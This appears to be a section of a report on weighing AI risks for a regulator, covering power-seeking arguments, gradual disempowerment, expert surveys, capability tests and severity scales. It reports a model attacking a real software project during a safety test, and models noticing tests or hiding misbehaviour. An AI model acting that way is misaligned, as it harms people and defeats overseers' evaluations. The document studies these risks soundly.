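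Loss of control and lasting tyranny can call for opposite precautions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Obedient machines would not refuse. Making AI models follow their operators' instructions more reliably reduces the risk that people lose control of AI, but it may also help a future dictator. An estimate that combines the two outcomes can't show whether this makes humanity safer.

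### Slow changes in people

People can lose a skill within months, as the clinicians who got worse at spotting tumours apparently did. Genetic change is much slower, but the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks (2024) suggests in *Smaller brains?* that AI could affect it by changing who survives and has children. He says that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia as writing and shared knowledge reduced how much people had to remember for themselves. If AI reduces this further, brains might shrink more. Births would then be safer, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to the AI.

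Brooks also thinks that a technology can start out helping people and end up living at their expense, as a parasite does. His example is social media, which helped people stay in touch but now leaves many users with too little time for sleep and friends. If this affected who had children, evolution might favour people who can ignore posts designed to enrage them. He admits this is speculative and he may well be wrong.

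*Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, also considers selection against brain functions that AI replaces, but warns that it could take thousands of generations. Gene variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, so they only affect people who inherit two copies. If such a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene, only one person in 10,000 has two of them. If those people have 1% more surviving children than everyone else, the variant takes about 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years, to go from 1% to 2%. Brain size depends on many genes, and some of the variants are common, so real change could be faster, but hardly fast enough to matter this century.

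Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a quicker route. Separate cells once combined into larger organisms that evolved as units, and he argues that people and AI could combine in a similar way. Parents would pass on their AI as well as their genes, by copying its algorithms to their children's devices. He thinks this could happen soon, since copying an algorithm is easy.

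None of this would obviously be a catastrophe. Bostrom, for example, does not mind if our descendants differ greatly from us. The danger is that people could come to depend on AI and be unable to manage if it fails or its owner withholds it. Losing skills could make them dependent within decades, so the regulator should probably worry about lost skills long before genetic change becomes a concern.

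### Would AI systems seek power?

The best-known argument for a takeover by AI is that systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes his version from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that pursue goals.
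2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the aims we intend than to build misaligned ones, whose aims differ from those, but which still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

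The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its six premises, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Giving each premise 80% yields 26%, while giving each 60% yields less than 5%, so moderate disagreements about the premises become large disagreements about the result. Carlsmith estimated about 5% in 2021 and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

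The argument relies on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess could both use more money and computers, and neither could achieve its goal after being switched off.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that this is enough. Money would be useful to him, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He says the argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power, or something like it, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and rejects two arguments for it.

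One argument for this risk starts from the fact that training often produces the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one system for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but then collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives everyone alive a tumour so that it can test more drugs.

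Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal does not make a system dangerous. For example, a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He adds that the real examples of misalignment mostly involve simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

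That test is weak evidence, because a system can know what is right without acting on it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that attacked a real software project during a test with its cybersecurity safeguards off. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks rarer. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. None of this comes close to disempowering humanity, but it does show that what a model says about right and wrong is a poor guide to its behaviour.

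The other argument is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals (in a certain sense of "most"), it is best to keep one's options open. Suppose a system can either shut down or enter a room with three positions and stay forever in any one of them. It has four possible end states. If we shuffle its preferences among them in every possible way, shutting down ranks first in only a quarter of the cases, and in the rest the system does better by avoiding shutdown. If the room had 99 positions, that would be true in 99% of cases.

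Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity, and that a system might keep its options open to help people. The result also depends on how we count the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the room still has three, then by the same reasoning the system would choose Dreamland in 1,000 cases out of 1,003. This would suggest that we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an intelligent system would realise that those states are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

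His last objection is that AI systems don't get their preferences at random. Most people are unlikely to harm an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many ways to harm her and few ways to help her. Upbringing makes some preferences far more likely than others, and training does the same for AI systems.

These are good objections to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that AI will seize power, but Carlsmith's argument could still hold without it. He says only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, while Thorstad asks for a reason to expect it of a wide range of agents. If companies run thousands of different models, a few bad ones might be enough, but it is then harder to explain how those few would overpower everybody else, including the well-behaved systems. Even if both arguments fail, it doesn't follow that the risk is small, because nobody has shown that training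 reliably prevents power-seeking.

Another argument for power-seeking is based on evolution. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them the drives for self-preservation and dominance that it gave animals. But selection can also make animals tamer. Brooks describes how people chased away or killed the more reactive wolves that came near them, which began to turn wolves into dogs. A company that withdraws misbehaving models selects for tameness in much the same way. But if it catches only some of the misbehaviour, it also selects for models that hide it.

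### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
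3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. A company can use its profits to lobby for weaker rules, which increase its profits.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests, people may lose the power to change anything, and eventually even the means to stay alive.

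In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do nearly all kinds of mental work, including the jobs people would otherwise have moved to.

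Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share that people control falls from 90% to 20%. People now have 200 units, more than twice the 90 they had before, but they no longer decide how most of the economy's resources are used. This is relative disempowerment, and few people might complain about it. It becomes absolute if AI systems then outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people can't afford food.

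Governments could also become less responsive to their citizens if they came to rely on taxes from AI companies. States that live off oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues say that this makes them less responsive to what citizens want. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to pay high taxes and staff the police.

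Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the problem. Citizens would depend on the government for everything they bought, while the government would no longer depend on their work. If it then stopped listening to them, they couldn't put pressure on it by going on strike.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this account too mechanical because it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. People react to what they believe a technology will do, and their reactions change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise lead people to restrict it long before it has made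 them powerless.

This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. They also expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

But competitive pressure doesn't always prevent restraint. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, although companies profited from them. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but their resistance won't necessarily make the future safe. He expects that AI could provoke major social conflict, and such conflict could itself do great damage.

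Gradual disempowerment should be easier to monitor than a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A regulator could collect these figures every year to track whether people were losing influence, but could not tell from them when the loss would become irreversible.

### Asking experts and forecasters

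Researchers also ask people to estimate the risk directly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They randomly gave respondents different versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to test whether the wording affected their answers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. They made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, although there were prizes for persuading others.

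A more recent survey, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), adapted one of the questions from Grace and colleagues for an audience at Harvard. The median answers from all three projects were:

| Published | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| 2023 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
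| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| 2024 | Another group of AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 2024 | Another group of AI researchers | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| 2026 | Audience at Harvard, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

Researchers who were asked about the risk of such a catastrophe from losing control of AI gave a median answer twice as high as those who were asked about the risk from AI in general. The two answers can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. The same thing happened in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, so it seems more likely.

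The choice of average matters too. On the most general question, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A campaigner and a sceptic could therefore both quote the survey accurately but give figures that differ by a factor of three.

Wording had a far bigger effect in an experiment with college graduates. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as odds. Their estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

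In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, doubts that AI researchers are so easily swayed. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This is a reasonable defence, but it would be better to ask the researchers for odds.

Critics also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, but self-selection probably did not produce the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, the median estimate was still 5%.

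Self-selection may have mattered more in the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend the event, so its answers are weak evidence of what people in general think.

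Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their average forecast for when AI would match people moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded. They know a lot about building AI, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

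The survey result also doesn't show which catastrophe the researchers had in mind. AI Impacts says that AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction, so shortening the result to "a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates it. The figure also doesn't show which risks the researchers would prioritize. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 73% did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents could have rated a scenario highly because they thought it was likely, terrible, or both.

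Forecasters' accuracy so far gives little guidance on whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests, the superforecasters by more. This may be a reason to distrust the superforecasters' very low estimate of extinction risk. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

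### What tests of current models can show

Capability tests give evidence about whether anyone could soon build systems powerful enough to be dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this figure has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, most of them in software. The figure now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would reach a full working year in a little under two years.

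The trend may not continue, but in the forecasting tournament a simple extrapolation of past trends did better than the typical individual forecaster. The bigger limitation is that METR tests what models can do, not what they would choose to do. A model that can finish a week's programming might use that ability for ordinary work, for seizing power, or for both. A model that fails half the time would also be unreliable at carrying out a plan to seize power.

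Behavioural tests fill part of this gap. When a model deceives people or attacks a target it should have left alone, the test shows that such behaviour is possible. It doesn't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, because researchers look for situations that provoke it. Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret if the model may have detected that it was being tested.

These results already undermine some of the sceptics' evidence. In November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years of speculation about self-improving machines had produced no examples, and that progress was slowing. Annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models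 approached that limit. Models have progressed rapidly on METR's harder tasks, including the kinds of work that go into building AI.

El Louadi's claim that no model has caused a catastrophe or tried to wipe out humanity is better supported. However, this record is evidence of safety only if we would have expected dangerous AI to do one of these things by now. If the danger comes from systems much more capable than today's, both optimists and pessimists would have predicted the same record so far.

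### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more durable sceptical case because its argument allows for rapid progress in AI. They expect AI to change the world about as much and as slowly as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, banks and governments will be similarly slow to hand important work to AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

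They also argue that a system, however clever, gets power only when people give it access to money, machines or other systems, and that people can limit that access, monitor its use and withdraw it. In their view, a system that followed instructions as blindly as Russell's cancer researcher would fail at many smaller jobs before anyone put it in charge of a large one. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to AI failures of every kind, and they oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies.

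The most important reply is that people may not keep these controls in place. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. A system might also behave well on every small job in order to be given a large one. This is harder to rule out than it was in 2025 because some newer models seemed to notice they were being tested, although noticing a test is much easier than hiding a plan for years.

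Slow adoption also wouldn't protect people from losing influence gradually. If AI took fifty years to replace most human work, it would be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and people could still end up with little influence. However, the voters and strikers Jedlička describes would have plenty of time to object.

AI's progress in 2026 is strong evidence against the view that it would soon stop improving, but it doesn't settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how quickly institutions will rely on AI, and a test of programming ability can't measure that. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that doesn't measure it either, because most of them can stop whenever they like. Better evidence would be a bank or an army that could no longer function without its AI systems, or one that had stopped checking what they did.

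### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on numbers like those in the table. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the base rate over millions of earlier journeys. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end civilisation, but they can calculate orbits from well-tested physics. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest only on judgement, because there is no record or tested theory to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that someone's intuition is not such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

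Experience won't correct the estimates quickly either. If the risk of extinction from AI between 2022 and 2100 was 3%, spread evenly over the period, the chance of reaching 2047 without extinction would be about 99%. If the risk was 0.38%, the chance would be 99.9%. Reaching 2047 would therefore give us almost no evidence about which group in the tournament was right.

AI Impacts answers that governments can't avoid guessing. Whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how much good and harm it will do, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. The survey also disproved the potentially reassuring claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. But AI Impacts treats the figures only as rough estimates that call for closer study, which is not very far from Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

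For file C, the regulator should ask how much its decision depends on the number. It might delay the release by a month so that outside experts can test the model's advice on biological weapons. If that delay is worthwhile even when the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, the regulator doesn't need to decide between 0.38% and 5%. Those figures cover all AI over many decades, and the risk from releasing a single model is presumably much lower. But a permanent ban might be reasonable at 5% and absurd at one in a million, so the regulator would be relying on a number that nobody can defend. It would need stronger evidence about this particular model, such as proof that it helps novices do something dangerous that they couldn't do before.

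## Scoring different harms on one severity scale

To rank its three files, the regulator has to compare wrong answers, wrongly stopped payments and a possible catastrophe. It could use a severity scale, a table that places different kinds of harm on common levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The ranking then depends heavily on how much worse each level is than the one below, and the table may not specify this.

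### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used such a scale to compare the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

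Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

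The definitions of the levels covered ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study.

Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives each risk a mean severity:

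| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Discrimination | At most 3.44 | Over 5% | 5–10% |
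| Loss of privacy | At most 3.44 | Over 5% | 5–10% |

False information scored almost as high as dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought it much less likely to end in catastrophe. The mean score changes little with the chance of catastrophe. Moving 5 of the 100 points from severe to catastrophic raises it by only 0.05, which equals the gap between the two risks' scores.

Discrimination and loss of privacy ranked below the top five, so neither averaged more than 3.44. In rating discrimination, one expert gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm, for a mean of 3.3 with no chance of catastrophe. A forecast with a 57.5% chance of catastrophe and otherwise negligible harm would have the same mean. Few people would treat those two forecasts alike, but a regulator who reads only the means could not tell them apart.

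Saeri and colleagues also asked all panelists to name up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on the most lists (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence at scale (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Discrimination and privacy were again outside the top five.

The rankings by concern and by severity sometimes differ. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The two subdomains that belong mainly under harm to public knowledge are false information, which was in the top five only for severity, and loss of consensus reality, which was in the top five only for concern. Someone could therefore argue either that experts worry about public knowledge or that they don't by choosing which ranking to cite.

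Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about ten percentage points each. This may mean that these risks are easier to reduce, or only that their chances were higher to begin with. The survey did not specify any mitigations, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones. Even with mitigations, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

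Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These risks overlap, so the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated as if they were independent, which would put it at 85% or more. For example, a terrorist attack using a bioweapon made with a model's help would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers might have contributed to it. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities are mainly causes of harm, so much of their severity comes from harms that also appear elsewhere on the list.

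### What the scale treats as equal

Safety engineers have traditionally tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to count other harms from AI as well. Half of the ten areas in the Delphi study concern these other harms.

All ten come from the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET developed the framework after classifying about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harmful AI (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). The framework separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. An outsider can usually verify a tangible harm, but CSET's reviewers often disagreed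 about intangible ones. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered real distress.

The framework had no severity levels. Hoffmann and Frase left those for later because researchers were still working out how to measure severity, especially for intangible harms. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, then used a language model to rate cases from the database on a severity scale based on CSET's categories. Saeri and colleagues adapted CSET's framework and an earlier scale by Mylius for their forecasts. Here are five of the ten areas, in shortened form:

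| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Content | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive at most | Noticeable bias at most | Small breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Clear or systemic discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
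| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence affecting thousands | Institutionalized discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalization | Apartheid-like conditions | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global loss of privacy |

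The scale works better for rating one incident than for forecasting everything a risk might do worldwide in five years. One expert pointed out that if AI put only 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the $10 million loss would count as substantial. Over five years, almost any widespread risk will do that much damage somewhere, so the bottom two levels are hardly usable. This probably helps explain why such different risks have similar means.

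The levels are also very wide. Both Australia's Robodebt scheme and a disaster that killed 900,000 people would count as severe. Severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion, so the €11.6 billion that the Dutch government set aside for its benefits scandal fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues raised the upper threshold after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

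Harms in the same row of the scale count as equally bad, so a breach of two million people's data is on the same level as apartheid-like conditions. Severe harm starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which works out at $1 million per casualty. Catastrophic harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. There is no obvious reason to value a life at a tenth as much in a larger disaster.

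The top level of the scale ranks a million deaths, a global breakdown of truth and trust, and a global loss of privacy as equally severe. A person who cares most about public knowledge might accept that, since a society that can't tell fact from fiction may be unable to prevent the next disaster. Someone else may think that no loss of privacy could be as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that getting experts to agree on the levels would take a separate study.

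The scale also puts a million deaths and human extinction on the same level. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive today, and humanity would recover from losing them. For a longtermist, the difference between these outcomes matters more than any other on the scale, because extinction would also prevent every future generation.

The word "catastrophic" can therefore mislead people who see only the percentages. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but in one of those tournaments a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, financial losses alone could qualify. One expert calculated that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another argued that cyberattacks involving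 AI were already doing catastrophic damage. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks probably averages the answers of people who counted this kind of damage with those of people who were imagining mass death.

The score for false information has a similar problem. One expert justified a high rating by the cost of scams, which the Repository lists separately under fraud. Those losses are serious, but they don't measure how much AI damages public knowledge. The scale has no separate area for that damage and divides it mostly between toxic content and democratic norms. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported incidents on a related scale, has since added a category for epistemic harm.

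Rights violations also score low because their severity level depends mostly on how many people are affected. One claimant who loses her income without a hearing will count as minor at most. That is reasonable for comparing totals, but anyone who thinks each person's entitlement matters regardless of the total will reject the method, whatever numbers go into it.

A regulator without a written scale would still have to make these comparisons, but nobody could check how it made them. The flaws in this scale are easy to find because Saeri and colleagues published the whole table.

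### Scoring the three files

Suppose the regulator's staff divide 100 points among the five levels for each file:

| File | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: voters' chatbot | 10 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| B: benefit-fraud score | 5 | 15 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| C: unreleased model | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

These numbers are invented, and 30 points for catastrophe would be very high for a single model, since the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to the dangerous capabilities of all AI systems together. But the pattern is realistic. The harm in file B is fairly predictable, while the harm in file C might be nothing or a disaster.

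Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 gives file B a mean of 3.10, file C 3.00 and file A 2.85, so the regulator would investigate the benefit-fraud score first. This calculation treats all the steps as equally large, so that going from severe to catastrophic is no worse than going from negligible to minor. Nothing in the scale supports that, and for financial loss the upper limit rises a hundredfold at each step from negligible to severe.

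The regulator can instead multiply. If each level is 100 times worse than the one below, the five levels are worth 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million. Here are the scores for several step sizes:

| Each level compared with the one below | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point more | 2.85 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Twice as bad | 4.60 | 5.15 | 7.00 |
| 10 times as bad | 743 | 802 | 3,162 |
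| 100 times as bad | 5.2 million | 5.3 million | 30.2 million |

If each severity level is 100 times as bad as the one below it, file C scores nearly six times as high as file B. File C leads as long as each level is more than about 11% worse than the one below. File B comes first only if the steps are almost equal, and hardly anyone believes that of a scale that runs from a minor injury such as a scraped knee to the end of humanity.

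Steep steps make the ranking depend almost entirely on the last column, so the result doesn't settle the matter in favour of file C. In file B, the 5 points for catastrophe produce 95% of the score, but they are also the least believable number in the row. A welfare program in one country will not kill a million people or abolish human rights across continents, and whoever entered 5 may have chosen it as a small round number. If the regulator moves those points to severe, file B's score falls from 5.3 million to about 305,000. File C would then lead even if its chance of catastrophe were 0.2% instead of 30%.

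If file B keeps its 5 points and the regulator decides that file C also deserves only 5, and assigns the other 25 to negligible, file B leads again. The regulator can usually defend its figures for the middle levels with audits and samples, but the figures that now decide the ranking rest mostly on judgement.

Separating extinction from other catastrophes makes this more extreme. Suppose 29 of file C's 30 points are for a disaster that kills a million people, and one is for extinction. Expected deaths are 290,000 from the disaster and 80 million from extinction, so the one extinction point accounts for more than 99% of the total, even without counting future generations. On the original scale, the regulator could add or remove that point without changing the score.

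It would be better to publish the whole row for each file, give extinction its own column, and show the ranking for several step sizes. If the same file ranks first at every step size, the regulator doesn't need to decide how much worse a catastrophe is. If the order changes, as it does here, at least everyone can see which assumption changed it.

The rule of using the highest applicable level avoids counting the same damage twice, but it also hides separate harms. In file B, claimants lose money, a fair hearing and equal treatment. If all three harms are substantial, the file scores the same as one with substantial financial loss and nothing else. The regulator could score each area in its own row first, and keep those rows next to the overall score.

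### Irreversibility and duration

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, argue that the severity of a harm also depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. This seems right, because an agency can repay a benefit but may not be able to return the home a family lost in the meantime. In file A, the election office can correct a false belief about the deadline until the day itself, but it can't recover the lost votes afterward.

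The scale already includes permanence in some areas. The levels for environmental damage rise from "reversible" to "irreversible", and the top level for democratic norms includes authoritarian "lock-in". Multiplying scores, for example by two for long-lasting harms and by ten for permanent ones, would count permanence twice in those areas but only once for privacy or injuries.

Duration can also be part of the amount. If 10,000 claimants each wrongly lose €500 a month for two months, the total is €10 million, which is substantial. If it goes on for five years, the total is €300 million, which is severe. That total already includes the extra time, so the regulator shouldn't multiply by duration again. For loss of liberty, the scale counts the people affected but not the days, so ten years in prison scores the same as ten hours in a cell.

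Recording both properties in separate columns is probably safest. Permanent harms also need a severity rating, because many of them are small. Losing the only copy of a holiday photo is permanent, for example, but that alone doesn't warrant a regulator's attention.

The study's scores are also a poor measure of long-run risk, because the experts estimated harm only up to September 2030. A slow loss of expertise, or of people's influence over their governments, might do little damage by then and a great deal by 2060. Saeri and colleagues chose five years, a sensible limit for a forecast, because experts could still base their answers on visible trends.

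### How far to trust the panel

The experts rated only their own fields, so the scores for different risks came from different people. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 71 in false information and 120 in dangerous capabilities. Specialists know more about a risk, but they may have chosen the field because it worried them. A difference of 0.05 between two risks' scores could easily come from differences between the people who rated them. The estimates for catastrophe are also imprecise, with plausible ranges of 8.9% to 18.1% for false information and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities.

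Self-selection may matter here too. Some experts nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 invited by the researchers or other participants completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. As specialists in AI risk, they may also give higher probabilities than superforecasters would, as the experts in the 2022 tournament did. Three rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings but can't show whether 21.5% is close to correct.

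Past incidents provide only a limited check on the panel's estimates. The panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, yet in an earlier version of its tracker, MIT found only one incident whose direct environmental damage was more than negligible. The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it would miss damage that builds up gradually from the electricity used by thousands of data centres. The low count therefore doesn't refute the 34 experts, but it is a reason to ask them what they had in mind.

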